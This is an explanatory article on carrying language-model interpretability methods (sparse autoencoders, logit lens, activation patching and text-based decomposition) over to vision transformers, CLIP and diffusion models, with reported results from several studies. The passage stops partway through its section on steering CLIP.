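# Language-model interpretability methods applied to vision transformers and image models

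## Why methods built for language models came back to images

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its output. Researchers examine the network's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the numbers each layer computes for a given input) to find out what the activations represent and which of them cause the output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

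The field started with image classifiers, moved to language models around 2021, and since 2023 has been carrying its newer methods back to images.

### The Circuits claims and their obstacle

The early work centred on InceptionV1, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into the thousand classes of the ImageNet dataset. After thousands of hours spent looking at its individual neurons, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, put forward three claims, which they labelled speculative:

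1. **Features.** The basic unit of a network is the feature, a direction in a layer's activation space that stands for one property of the input. A direction here means a weighted combination of neurons, and often a single neuron will do.
2. **Circuits.** Weights connect features into circuits, small parts of the network's computation graph that a person can study and understand.
3. **Universality.** Similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks.

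The evidence for features and circuits was much better than the evidence for universality, the claim that similar features form in different networks. In a convolutional network, the weights between two neurons form a small grid, with one weight for each relative position, so a researcher can see which earlier features excite a later neuron, and where. For example, the weights into one car neuron in a middle layer show that it responds to windows at the top of its field and wheels at the bottom. Olah and colleagues had also seen a couple of low-level features, including curve detectors, in several convolutional networks, but they called this evidence for universality anecdotal.

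The obstacle was polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. One InceptionV1 neuron fires for cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no subtle property that the three share. Such neurons make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one connection between them amounts to 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

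Part of the cause was visible in the car circuit. The car neuron detects only cars, but in the next layer the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues named this superposition. An $n$-dimensional space has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones, so a layer can represent more features than it has neurons, provided that few of them are active together. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) later produced the effect on purpose by training a tiny network to represent five synthetic features in two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when all were constantly active, but represented more when they were rarely active. The researchers left open how far this applies to real networks, though they observed that neurons that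 respond to a single feature, common in InceptionV1's early layers, seem to be rare in large language models.

Olah had by then moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and in December 2021 he, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues applied the approach to language models. They did so because these models were spreading into everyday use and people kept discovering behaviours that nobody had expected. A transformer, the design behind such models, holds one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). It alternates between layers of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which process each token separately. The 2021 work covered only models with at most two layers and no MLPs, partly because the group had made so little progress in understanding MLPs.

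The lasting idea was the residual stream, the running vector for each token to which every attention head and MLP adds its output. Because these outputs are added together, a researcher can split the final vector into one term per component. However, there is no reason to expect the stream's individual coordinates to be meaningful, since one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically. Inspecting units one at a time, as people had done with InceptionV1, therefore makes little sense in the residual stream. Researchers needed tools that find meaningful directions and tools that test what a component causes.

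### One photograph through a vision transformer

Those tools could return to images because image models had meanwhile become transformers themselves. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, fed pictures to a standard transformer with as few changes as they could manage. The result is the vision transformer, or ViT. Take a colour photograph of a cat, 224 pixels on each side, and the ViT-B/32 model ("Base" size, 32-pixel patches):

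1. The model cuts the image into squares. An image of height $H$ and width $W$ gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches of side $P$, here $224 \times 224 / 32^2 = 49$.
2. Each patch holds $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ numbers. One learned matrix $\mathbf{E}$ maps them to a vector of 768 numbers, the patch token.
3. The model puts one extra learned vector, the CLS token, in front of the 49, which makes 50. It also adds a learned position vector to each, because attention alone carries no information about where a patch sat in the picture.
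4. The 50 vectors pass through 12 blocks. With LN for a rescaling step (layer normalisation) and MSA for the attention layer with its 12 heads, block $\ell$ computes
$$\mathbf{z}'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}_{\ell-1})) + \mathbf{z}_{\ell-1}, \qquad \mathbf{z}_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}'_\ell)) + \mathbf{z}'_\ell .$$
The added terms $\mathbf{z}_{\ell-1}$ and $\mathbf{z}'_\ell$ are the residual stream.
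5. After the last block the model discards the patch tokens and reads only the CLS vector, which has gathered information from the patches through attention. A linear layer turns it into 1,000 scores, called logits, and the highest score is the prediction: tabby cat, if all goes well.

Every layer of a convolutional network has built-in assumptions about images, for instance that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same wherever it appears. A vision transformer (ViT) has almost none of these. Its attention layers span the whole image from the start, and it has to learn from data which patches are adjacent. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViTs trained on mid-sized datasets were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size, but matched or outperformed them when trained on 14 million to 300 million images.

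### CLIP and image generators

CLIP does without a fixed list of classes. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million images with their captions. The image encoder can be the same ViT-B/32, with the scoring layer replaced by a linear map into a space that both encoders share. For image $i$ and caption $j$ in a batch, the training objective uses the score

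$$s_{ij} = e^{t}\cos(I_i, T_j),$$

where $I_i$ and $T_j$ are the two output vectors and $t$ is a learned scale. Training raises the score of the true pairs and lowers all the others. With a batch of 32,768 pairs, that means picking 32,768 correct matches out of about a billion possible ones. To classify the cat photograph, one embeds the names of the candidate classes as text and picks the name whose vector lies closest to the image's. The classes can be anything, and there are none until somebody supplies them.

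Text-to-image diffusion models generate an image from a caption. Training mixes random noise $\epsilon$ into an image $x_0$ to get $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as the step number $t$ grows. It then adjusts a denoising network until the network can predict $\epsilon$ from the noisy image, $t$ and the caption. Generation starts from pure noise and applies the same network repeatedly, often tens of times, removing some of the predicted noise each time. Many systems do this on a compressed version of the image and decode it at the end.

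A text encoder processes the caption, and early versions of the open model Stable Diffusion used CLIP's. Cross-attention layers let each position in the image draw information from the caption's tokens. The two main designs for the denoising network are the U-Net and the diffusion transformer. The U-Net is largely convolutional and shrinks the image representation before enlarging it again. The diffusion transformer works on patches, much as a ViT does.

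### The methods

A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a response to superposition. It rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d ,$$

where $f$ usually has many more entries than $x$ and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the error $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$ and at the same time, through a penalty or a hard limit, keeps most entries of $f$ at zero. L0 is the number of features active at once. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most, and they can add its vector (a column of $W_d$) to the residual stream to steer the model. Nothing in the training objective rewards a feature for meaning something to a person; that has to be checked afterwards.

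A **transcoder** has the same form, but it learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. Its sparse features can therefore approximate the layer's computation as well as describe a vector. A cross-layer transcoder also writes to later layers.

**Activation patching** tests whether an internal activation affects a model's output. Suppose a model labels picture A a tabby cat and picture B a Border collie. The researcher saves an activation from the run on B, runs the model on A, replaces the matching activation with the saved one, and measures how far the output moves towards "Border collie". In March 2024, Joseph announced the Prisma software library in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* and reported a patch that flips a ViT's answer from "tabby cat" to "Border collie" by changing the CLS position in a single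 attention head of a late layer. Joseph left it as an open problem whether that head decides between cats and dogs on other images.

Patching every component separately is slow. ViT-B/32 has 12 layers of 12 heads and 50 positions, so testing each head at each position takes 7,200 runs. **Attribution patching** estimates all of them from two forward passes and one backward pass. With $m$ for the output being measured and $a$ for an activation,

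$$\Delta m \approx (a_B - a_A)\cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\Big|_{A}.$$

This is a straight-line approximation, and it goes wrong where the network's response bends sharply between the two values.

**Causal tracing** uses patching to find where a model stores a piece of knowledge. Researchers corrupt the input until the model no longer gives the right answer, then restore internal states from the clean run one at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* credits Meng and colleagues with using it in 2022 to show how much factual recall in language models depends on the middle-layer MLPs. Researchers can then make a closed-form edit at a location found this way, using one formula instead of gradient training to compute the change to a weight matrix.

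### What does not carry over

*Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* concludes that language-model methods extend to image-and-text models with "moderate adjustments". That seems right for the formulas, since sparse autoencoders and activation patching work on vectors, whether those come from words or pieces of a photograph. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the inputs and interpreting the outputs.

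Text comes from a fixed vocabulary, which in CLIP's text encoder has 49,152 entries. A researcher studying a language model can compare an internal vector with every entry and read off the nearest words. Image patches are continuous, and two photographs need not share a single one, so there is no equivalent list to compare against. Joseph gives the example of a yellow patch on a goldfinch, which could stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". ImageNet's thousand classes can serve as a makeshift dictionary, but they miss most of what a picture contains. One advantage of continuous pixels is that a researcher can adjust them in small steps until a neuron fires strongly, as Olah and colleagues did with InceptionV1. Words can't be adjusted this way directly.

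Attention in a ViT also runs in both directions. In a GPT-style model, each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens, so the computation has an order that researchers can follow. In a ViT, any patch can take information from any other in the first block, and it can be unclear which way the information went. Some findings from language models can't even be defined for image patches. For instance, an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came after it, but an image patch has no obvious next patch.

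Patching experiments need pairs of inputs that differ in only one respect. This is often easy with text, where one city's name can be swapped for another and the rest of the sentence left alone. In an image, a cat covers many patches, and a photograph with a dog in its place will usually also differ in outline, fur and shadow. Greying out the cat or covering it with noise produces a picture unlike the model's training data, so some of the measured effect may come from the picture's strangeness. William Rudman of Brown University, in the abstract of his MIT CSAIL talk *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, blames the neglect of multimodal models on the lack of good ways to corrupt an image. He was introducing a new corruption scheme, which may be a reason to discount his explanation slightly, but the problem is real.

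Sequence length is a fairly small problem for ViT-B/32, which handles 50 tokens per image, while the language model GPT-2 can take up to 1,024 at once. Length quickly becomes a bigger problem with smaller patches, because the compute needed for attention grows with the square of the number of tokens. The same photograph gives 196 patch tokens with 16-pixel patches and 256 with 14-pixel patches. By comparison, a test sentence for a language model may have a dozen tokens, and the experimenter usually knows which two or three matter.

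Image models also differ from language models in their outputs. A language model predicts a next token at every position, and each prediction is a list of scores for known words. A ViT classifier produces one such list, from the CLS token alone. CLIP's image encoder produces an embedding, so researchers have to choose captions to compare it with before they can say that a patch "changed the answer", and different captions may give a different result. A diffusion model produces a picture, which a person or a second model has to judge. The same component also runs at every denoising step, and it may do different things early and late. Joseph expected this repeated denoising to require a larger conceptual leap than anything in vision transformers.

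## Reading a vision transformer's layers and heads directly

A vision transformer's residual stream is a running sum, so a researcher can learn a good deal from it without training a dictionary of features. One option is to apply the final classifier to the stream partway through the model. The other is to split the final CLS vector into the terms that each component added.

### The logit lens on patches

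The first option is called the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020. In a ViT, the lens takes the final classifier's matrix, here called $\mathbf{E}$, and applies it to any token $i$ after any block $b$:

$$\mathbf{p}_i^b = \mathbf{E}\,\mathbf{x}_i^b .$$

This amounts to deleting every block between $b$ and the classifier.

On the CLS token, the lens shows how a prediction forms across the layers. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) ran 5,000 images through a 24-layer ViT and found that the top classes in the final ranking tend to settle in order, the first-ranked class before the second and so on, as words do in text models. The lens can also give meaningful results on patch tokens, although training applies the classifier only to the CLS token. When Joseph applied it to a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, it labelled the cat's patches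 as cat and the toilet's patches as toilet, producing a rough segmentation map from a model that was not trained to segment. It also makes odd errors, such as labelling the middle of a green apple as a bagel in another picture.

In *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) measured the effect on seven ViT variants, using images with outlined objects. In the last block, the correct class ranked first for 61% of patch tokens in ViT-B/32, 67% in ViT-B/16 and 73% in the larger ViT-L/16.

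These labels depend on information that patches exchange through attention, not just on the pixels under each patch. When Vilas and colleagues cut all attention between patches in ViT-B/32, the rate fell from 61% to 0.1%, whereas cutting the patches off from the CLS token changed nothing. Background patches also carried the object's class. The rate was 72% on the object and 56% off it, so the contrast between object and background can be much weaker than the cat picture suggests. Even when the object's patches were removed from the input, the background patches gave the right class 39% of the time, presumably because the model had learned which surroundings go with which objects.

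The lens works poorly on early layers. In Joseph's layer-by-layer readout of a 12-block model, an animal first appeared at the input to block 9, labelled as a dog. The cat appeared one block later. Vision-language models, which pass image tokens through a language model, show the same pattern even though the lens can decode to a full vocabulary there. In an example from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), the image tokens covering a plate were uninformative in the early layers and decoded to "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers on.

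A layer that the lens can't read may still contain information about the class, in directions that the final classifier doesn't use. Vilas and colleagues found that linear probes, small classifiers trained separately for each layer and position, decoded the class more accurately than the lens in some inner layers. However, the probes' scores did not significantly predict which patches mattered to the model's decision. A gradient-based score predicted this better. It applies the lens to the CLS token and estimates how much the lens's output for the correct class would rise if the CLS token attended more to a given patch.

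### Maps that come out inverted

Most early demonstrations used standard ImageNet classifiers, and the choice of model matters a lot. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) applied the patch lens to dozens of pretrained models. For each image, they compared the correct class's average score on the object's patches with its average on the background, then counted how often the object scored higher. For CLIP-type models, which have no classifier, they used each patch's similarity to a caption such as "a photo of a cat" as the score.

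The object scored higher than the background in at least two thirds of images for 19 of the 25 classifiers, and in over 98% for the standard ViT-B/16. Four classifiers gave inverted maps, with the background scoring higher in most images. Model size alone could change the result, since the object scored higher in 92% of images for DeiT-B/16, an ImageNet classifier, but in only 1.4% for the smaller DeiT-S/16. All 26 CLIP-type models gave inverted maps, and in OpenAI's CLIP-B/32 the object scored higher in only 2.3% of images. Poor classification doesn't explain the inversions, since almost all the classifiers were more than 88% accurate.

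Schaffer and colleagues also proved that a perfect classifier can have an inverted map. Their toy transformer has one attention layer, whose value matrix (the matrix applied to each token before attention adds the tokens up) is a multiple of the identity, $\mathbf{W}_V = (N+1)\alpha\mathbf{I}$ for $N$ patches. With suitable weights elsewhere, every $\alpha > 0$ and every $\alpha \le -1$ gives exactly the same class scores, so training on those scores can't favour one range over the other. On average, the object's patches score higher than the background when $\alpha > 0$ and lower when $\alpha \le -1$. The proof doesn't explain why a real model ends up with a normal or an inverted map, but in experiments on synthetic images, two training runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes produced one of each.

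Position encoding and training length also affect how well the lens works. *LookHere* (2024), which proposes a new position encoding for ViTs, reports that the lens separated object patches from background patches in its own models, but that models with other position encodings needed much longer training before it did so. Researchers using a patch map as evidence about a particular model should first check the map against images whose objects have been outlined.

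### CLIP's image embedding as a sum

CLIP gives good segmentations all the same if one computes a different quantity. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, started from the finished image embedding. With $P$ for the linear map into the space CLIP shares between images and text, the embedding is

$$M(I) = P\,\mathbf{z}^0_{\mathrm{cls}} + \sum_{l} P\,[\mathrm{MSA}^l]_{\mathrm{cls}} + \sum_{l} P\,[\mathrm{MLP}^l]_{\mathrm{cls}} ,$$

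where $[\cdot]_{\mathrm{cls}}$ is what a layer adds to the CLS token. Each attention layer's term is itself a sum over its heads $h$ and the tokens $i$ that they draw on:

$$P\,[\mathrm{MSA}^l]_{\mathrm{cls}} = \sum_h \sum_i c_{i,l,h}, \qquad c_{i,l,h} = P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, \mathbf{z}_i^{l-1} .$$

Here $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the attention weight from the CLS token to token $i$, and $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ is the head's fixed value-output matrix, which determines what it copies. The final layer normalisation would prevent this decomposition into a sum, so its scale is fixed at the value from the actual run and folded into $P$. Summing $c_{i,l,h}$ over tokens gives each head's contribution, and summing over layers and heads gives each patch's contribution. Every term is a vector in the shared space, so one can compare it with any caption's embedding.

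To test which terms matter, Gandelsman and colleagues used mean-ablation, which replaces a term with its average over many images. Replacing all the MLP terms at once lowered ViT-L/14's ImageNet accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%. The attention terms before the last four layers also had little effect. Nearly all of the direct effect comes from the attention heads in the last four layers (64 heads in ViT-L/14).

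For segmentation, the method scores each patch's total contribution against a caption naming the object, subtracts the average score over all ImageNet class names, and applies a threshold. On 4,276 images with outlined objects, it classified 75.2% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 70.3% for GradCAM, the best older heatmap method on that measure.

This is compatible with the inverted maps that Schaffer and colleagues found in CLIP. The lens decodes the patch vector, while $c_{i,l,h}$ measures what the CLS token received from that patch after the head's matrix transformed it. In the toy model with negative $\alpha$, the value matrix flips the sign of an inverted patch vector before it reaches the CLS token. Something similar may happen in CLIP, but Schaffer and colleagues tested the decoding of patch tokens, not this decomposition.

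### Labelling heads with text

A head's contribution varies from image to image, and a useful label should describe that variation. Gandelsman and colleagues looked for a small set of captions $\mathcal{T}$ that captures as much of it as possible. For $K$ images with head outputs $c_1,\dots,c_K$ and average $c_{\mathrm{avg}}$, they wanted to maximise

$$V(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl\lVert \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}(c_k - c_{\mathrm{avg}})\bigr\rVert^2 ,$$

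where $\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the space spanned by the captions' embeddings. No formula gives the best set, so their algorithm, TextSpan, picks captions one at a time:

1. Collect the head's output on every image, and embed a pool of 3,498 image descriptions written by ChatGPT. Keep only the part of each embedding that lies in the space the head writes to.
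2. Take the dot product of every description with every head output.
3. Choose the description whose dot products vary most across images.
4. Remove that description's direction from all the head outputs and from all the remaining descriptions, so that the next choice has to capture something new.
5. Repeat until there are enough descriptions, for example 60.

Some heads in ViT-L/14 came out with a clear theme and others didn't. Layers are numbered from 0 to 23.

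| Head | Some of its top descriptions | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 21, head 11 | Arizona desert; Cyprus; Seoul | geographical location |
| Layer 22, head 1 | semicircular arch; isosceles triangle; oval | shape |
| Layer 22, head 8 | the letters V, F and D | letters |
| Layer 23, head 10 | six subjects; four people; the number 3 | counting |
| Layer 20, head 10 | a bowl; nostalgic pathways; a laptop | none obvious |

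When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each late head's output with its projection onto its 60 descriptions and averaged out everything else, the model still reached 72.8% accuracy. This is weaker evidence for the labels than it sounds, because the model divides its 1,024-number vectors among 16 heads. Each head can therefore write to at most 64 dimensions, and almost any 60 independent directions would recover most of its output. Stronger evidence is that the descriptions did better than common words or random directions at every set size they tried, including sets of only ten.

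TextSpan also can't find a property that no description in the pool mentions, or one that CLIP's text encoder represents badly. After seeing their first results, the researchers asked ChatGPT for more descriptions of the patterns they had noticed, such as colours and letters. That probably made the labels of some heads look tidier. For heads without a clear theme, they offer three explanations: the head has no coherent role, the pool lacks the right words, or the head has a role only in combination with others.

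A better test of a label is whether it predicts what happens when one removes the head. The Waterbirds dataset pastes water birds and land birds onto water and land backgrounds, and models tend to misclassify a water bird on land. Gandelsman and colleagues used the labels to pick heads that seemed to encode location, then mean-ablated their direct contributions. In ViT-L/14, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 47.7% to 72.9% with no further training. Ablating ten random heads also raised accuracy, to 57.7% in the best of five tries, so perhaps 15 of the 25 points are due to choosing the right heads. The gain over random heads was 5 points in ViT-B/16 and 6 in ViT-H/14. The location labels therefore seem accurate enough to be useful, but the experiment doesn't test the labels for counting, shape or letters.

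### Neurons that act through later heads

Analyzing only direct effects on the output leaves out most of the network. For instance, Joseph found first-layer heads in an ImageNet ViT whose attention follows the image's geometry, including one for corners and one for edges. Early heads like these contribute almost nothing directly to the output, so a caption can't describe their role, but later layers may well depend on them.

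The MLPs have the same problem. Their direct effect in CLIP is close to constant across images. The obvious alternative is to ablate a neuron and let the change run through the rest of the model, which measures its full indirect effect. That tends to understate a neuron's role, because other neurons encode the same concept and make up for the loss. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, therefore isolated one kind of indirect path, from a neuron through the later attention heads and then straight to the output. For neuron $n$ in layer $l$, this second-order effect is

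$$\phi_n^l(I) = \sum_{l'>l}\sum_h\sum_i \bigl(p_i^{l,n}\,a_i^{l',h}\bigr)\bigl(P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}\bigr),$$

where $p_i^{l,n}$ is the neuron's activation on token $i$, $a_i^{l',h}$ is the attention from the CLS token to that token in a later head, and $w^{l,n}$ is the fixed vector that the neuron writes. The second bracket doesn't depend on the image.

In layer 9 of CLIP's ViT-B/32, ImageNet accuracy was 52.3% after ablating every neuron's full indirect effect, but 29.6% after ablating only the second-order terms. The first ablation measures how much accuracy the model loses once later layers have compensated, while the second measures how much the second-order terms contribute in an ordinary run.

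Each neuron's second-order effect was large on fewer than 2% of images, and a single direction in the shared space approximated that effect well. Gandelsman and colleagues then wrote the direction as a weighted sum of a few captions. Many neurons were polysemantic, which is the problem sparse autoencoders are meant to address. For example, one neuron's captions include a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and a yacht.

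These mixtures allowed an unusually direct test of the neuron descriptions. The researchers looked for words that influential neurons tie to the wrong class, had a language model write captions combining those words with the right class, and gave the captions to an image generator. After they removed faulty images by hand, about 23% of the dog pictures led CLIP to choose "deer" over "dog". The rate was 5% to 8% for four other pairs of classes, and about 1% at best when neurons were chosen at random. The success rates are modest, but the descriptions predicted mistakes on new images, which labels that merely sounded plausible would not do.

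The second-order effect still covers only part of what a neuron does. It treats attention weights as fixed, so it misses any effect the neuron has on where later heads attend. It also ignores the neuron's effect on other neurons. Patching experiments can detect both because they rerun the model after each change.

### Models without a text encoder

Captions can label CLIP's components because CLIP has a text encoder that shares their output space. Most vision transformers have nothing of the kind. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, extended the method to five other families: DeiT, Swin and MaxViT, which are ImageNet classifiers, and DINO and DINOv2, which learn from images without labels. Their software works backwards from the output through the computation graph and splits every linear step into its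 terms, so nobody has to derive a new decomposition for each architecture. It then learns a linear map $f_i$ into CLIP's space for each component's contribution $c_i$, minimising

$$1 - \cos\Bigl(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\, z_{\mathrm{CLIP}}\Bigr) + \lambda\sum_i \lVert f_i^{\top} f_i - I\rVert ,$$

averaged over images, where $z_{\mathrm{CLIP}}$ is CLIP's own embedding of the same image. The second term keeps each map close to a rotation. Without it, a map could enlarge a minor part of a component's output and make it look like the main one.

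The mapping loses a lot of information. DeiT-B/16 has its own ImageNet classifier, so Balasubramanian and colleagues could run TextSpan directly on its heads and MLPs, using class names, and compare the top ten labels with those obtained through CLIP. On average, only 18.5% matched exactly, though some of the others were close. With a single shared map, 8% matched, and picking ten of the thousand classes at random would give about 1%. The learned maps carry some information across, but not enough to rely on the label of any one component.

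They also found no simple correspondence between components and properties. Many components encoded the same property, particularly in models trained on ImageNet. In Swin and MaxViT, single components responded only weakly to any property, and only combinations of components encoded one well. This supports the third of Gandelsman and colleagues' explanations for heads without a clear theme. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore gave up on naming heads. They scored every component for every property by how closely its contribution tracks that property in the full representation.

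Ablating the ten components that scored as most specific to location raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in all six models tested, for example from 73% to 82% in DeiT and from 80% to 91% in DINO. The scores were also used to choose components for image search, which compared images in the model's own space without using the learned maps. Given a handbag with a leopard print, the components that scored highest for pattern retrieved leopards, and those that scored highest for fabric retrieved other glossy bags.

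## Sparse autoencoders on CLIP and other image encoders

A polysemantic CLIP neuron responds to several things, such as limousines, pinstriped suits and yachts, so captions can describe it only as a mixture. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to find features that each have a single meaning. To use one on an image encoder, researchers have to choose which of the encoder's vectors for each image to train it on, and how to find out what each feature responds to.

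### Training an SAE on image tokens

Many image SAEs use the TopK design. For an activation vector $x$, it computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x-b_{\mathrm{pre}})+b_{\mathrm{enc}})\bigr), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Since $k$ fixes the sparsity, the loss only has to measure reconstruction error. A plain ReLU SAE leaves out TopK and adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$ to the loss. Both designs have a drawback, as Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, point out. The penalty makes an SAE underestimate how active its features are, because smaller activations cost less. TopK allows every input the same number of features, whether the picture shows an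 empty sky or a street market.

*Prisma* (2025), which accompanies the software library Joseph announced a year earlier, covers SAEs for the CLS token alone, for the patch tokens alone and for all tokens together. An SAE on a late CLS vector describes the image as a whole, without locations. An SAE on patches can show where a feature is active, but training it involves far more data. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained on DINOv2 patches for 50 passes through ImageNet, each with over 250 million vectors.

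Researchers choose dictionary size based mostly on judgement and available memory. The *Prisma* SAEs map 768 dimensions to 49,152 features, or 64 per dimension, while Fel and colleagues usually used five per dimension. At the larger size, the SAE's two matrices hold about 75 million weights, almost as many as the image encoder itself.

To display a feature, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, worked at several levels. Their PatchSAE has 49,152 features and learns from all tokens in the second-last layer of CLIP's ViT-B/16. With $h_{i,j}[s]$ for the activation of feature $s$ on token $j$ of image $i$, and a small threshold $\tau$, they defined

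$$a_{i,j}[s] = \mathbb{1}\bigl(h_{i,j}[s] > \tau\bigr), \qquad a_i[s] = \sum_j a_{i,j}[s], \qquad a_c[s] = \sum_{i\in c} a_i[s].$$

The raw patch activations form a map that highlights, for example, the yellow flowers in a photograph. The image count $a_i$ measures how much of a picture activates the feature, and the class count $a_c$ shows which features are typical of a class. The pictures that activate a feature most are called its reference images.

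Lim and colleagues also computed the entropy of the reference images' class labels, weighted by activation. An entropy of zero means all the images belong to one class. Among the features they could interpret, low-entropy features tended to represent something specific, such as a class, and high-entropy ones a shared style. One feature responded to the word "MILK" written in a picture. The researchers could find no meaning in many of the high-entropy features that activated rarely and weakly.

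Lim and colleagues used the SAE to study what happens when CLIP is adapted to a new task by MaPLe, a method that trains a few extra input tokens without changing the model's weights. On a dataset of flowers, MaPLe raised accuracy on the classes it had trained on from 56% to 88%, yet the most active features for each class hardly changed. The exception was satellite images, where accuracy rose from 43% to 73% and about four new features per class became highly active, alongside seven that were highly active both before and after. They conclude that adaptation mostly connects existing features to classes in new ways. An SAE trained on the original CLIP might miss a concept that only the adapted model has, so they repeated some tests with an SAE trained on the adapted model.

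### Why patches activate so many features

SAEs on image encoders can have surprisingly many features active at once. *Prisma* reports an L0 (the number of active features) of about 500 or more per patch in CLIP's ViT-B/32, compared with 12 to 74 per token for SAEs on the language model GPT-2 Small. One SAE on the encoder used with the image generator Kandinsky had an L0 of 122,631. SAEs are meant to give short descriptions, and 500 features for every patch are too many for a person to read.

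One possible explanation in *Prisma* is that images have fewer tokens. GPT-2 takes up to 1,024 tokens and ViT-B/32 takes 50, so each image token might have to hold about 20 times as much of the input. Dividing 500 by 20 gives 25, which is within GPT-2's range. Dividing the Kandinsky figure by its 256 patches gives 479, and dividing again by 4, because GPT-2's limit is four times 256, gives 120.

This rescaling is equivalent to comparing the total number of active features per input. An image with 50 tokens and 500 active features per token has 25,000 in total, which falls within the range of 12,000 to 76,000 for a full GPT-2 window. The corrected Kandinsky figure is still above that range. An image and a thousand tokens of text need not contain the same amount of information, however, and GPT-2 can also run on a 50-token text, where the token counts match and the correction disappears. A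 fairer test would be to train identical SAEs on ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16. ViT-B/16 divides the same image into four times as many patches, so its L0 per patch should be about a quarter as high if the rescaling is valid.

Patches may also contain more information than words. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reports an L0 of 300 to 700 on the patch tokens of ViT-B/32, with higher values near the centre of the image, where photographers usually put the subject. The CLS token starts out about as sparse as a GPT-2 token and becomes much denser around layers 6 and 7. Information content could explain these differences, but the number of tokens can't, because it is the same in all these cases.

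L0 also depends on the SAE's training, since a stronger sparsity penalty lowers L0 but raises reconstruction error. On DINOv2's patches, Fel and colleagues explained 89.5% of the variance with a TopK SAE that had about 200 of its 2,000 features active. An L0 of 500 therefore means little without the reconstruction error, and a fair comparison with GPT-2 would hold that error fixed.

The encoder's training may matter too, since CLIP's objective doesn't reward sparse activations. A CLIP-type model trained to be sparse, discussed below, represents a whole image with fewer than 500 features and classifies about as well as its dense counterpart. Images probably need more features per token than text, but a figure like 122,631 seems to reflect that particular SAE more than the images themselves.

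### Reconstructions that lower the loss

Replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction normally makes the model slightly worse, because the reconstruction loses information. *Prisma* reports that some reconstructions lower the loss instead. The SAE may be removing noise in these cases, though the lower loss doesn't prove it.

The drops are tiny, however. CLIP's loss in these tests is around 6.76, and assigning equal probability to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give $\ln 1000 \approx 6.91$. CLIP classifies most of these images correctly, so the loss was probably computed from raw cosine similarities, without the learned scale $e^t$ that normally spreads them out. If so, the loss may change slightly without any change in CLIP's predictions.

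Accuracy is a better guide, and it fell in both tests that measured it. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) replaced the last layer's CLS token with its reconstruction from a *Prisma* SAE, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.8% to 67.5%. Lim and colleagues saw a drop from 68.25% to 64.82% with PatchSAE.

### Steering CLIP

If a feature means what its top images suggest, increasing it should push the model's output towards that meaning. Joseph and colleagues set one feature at a time to a high value on all patches and measured how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Their steerability score is, in effect,

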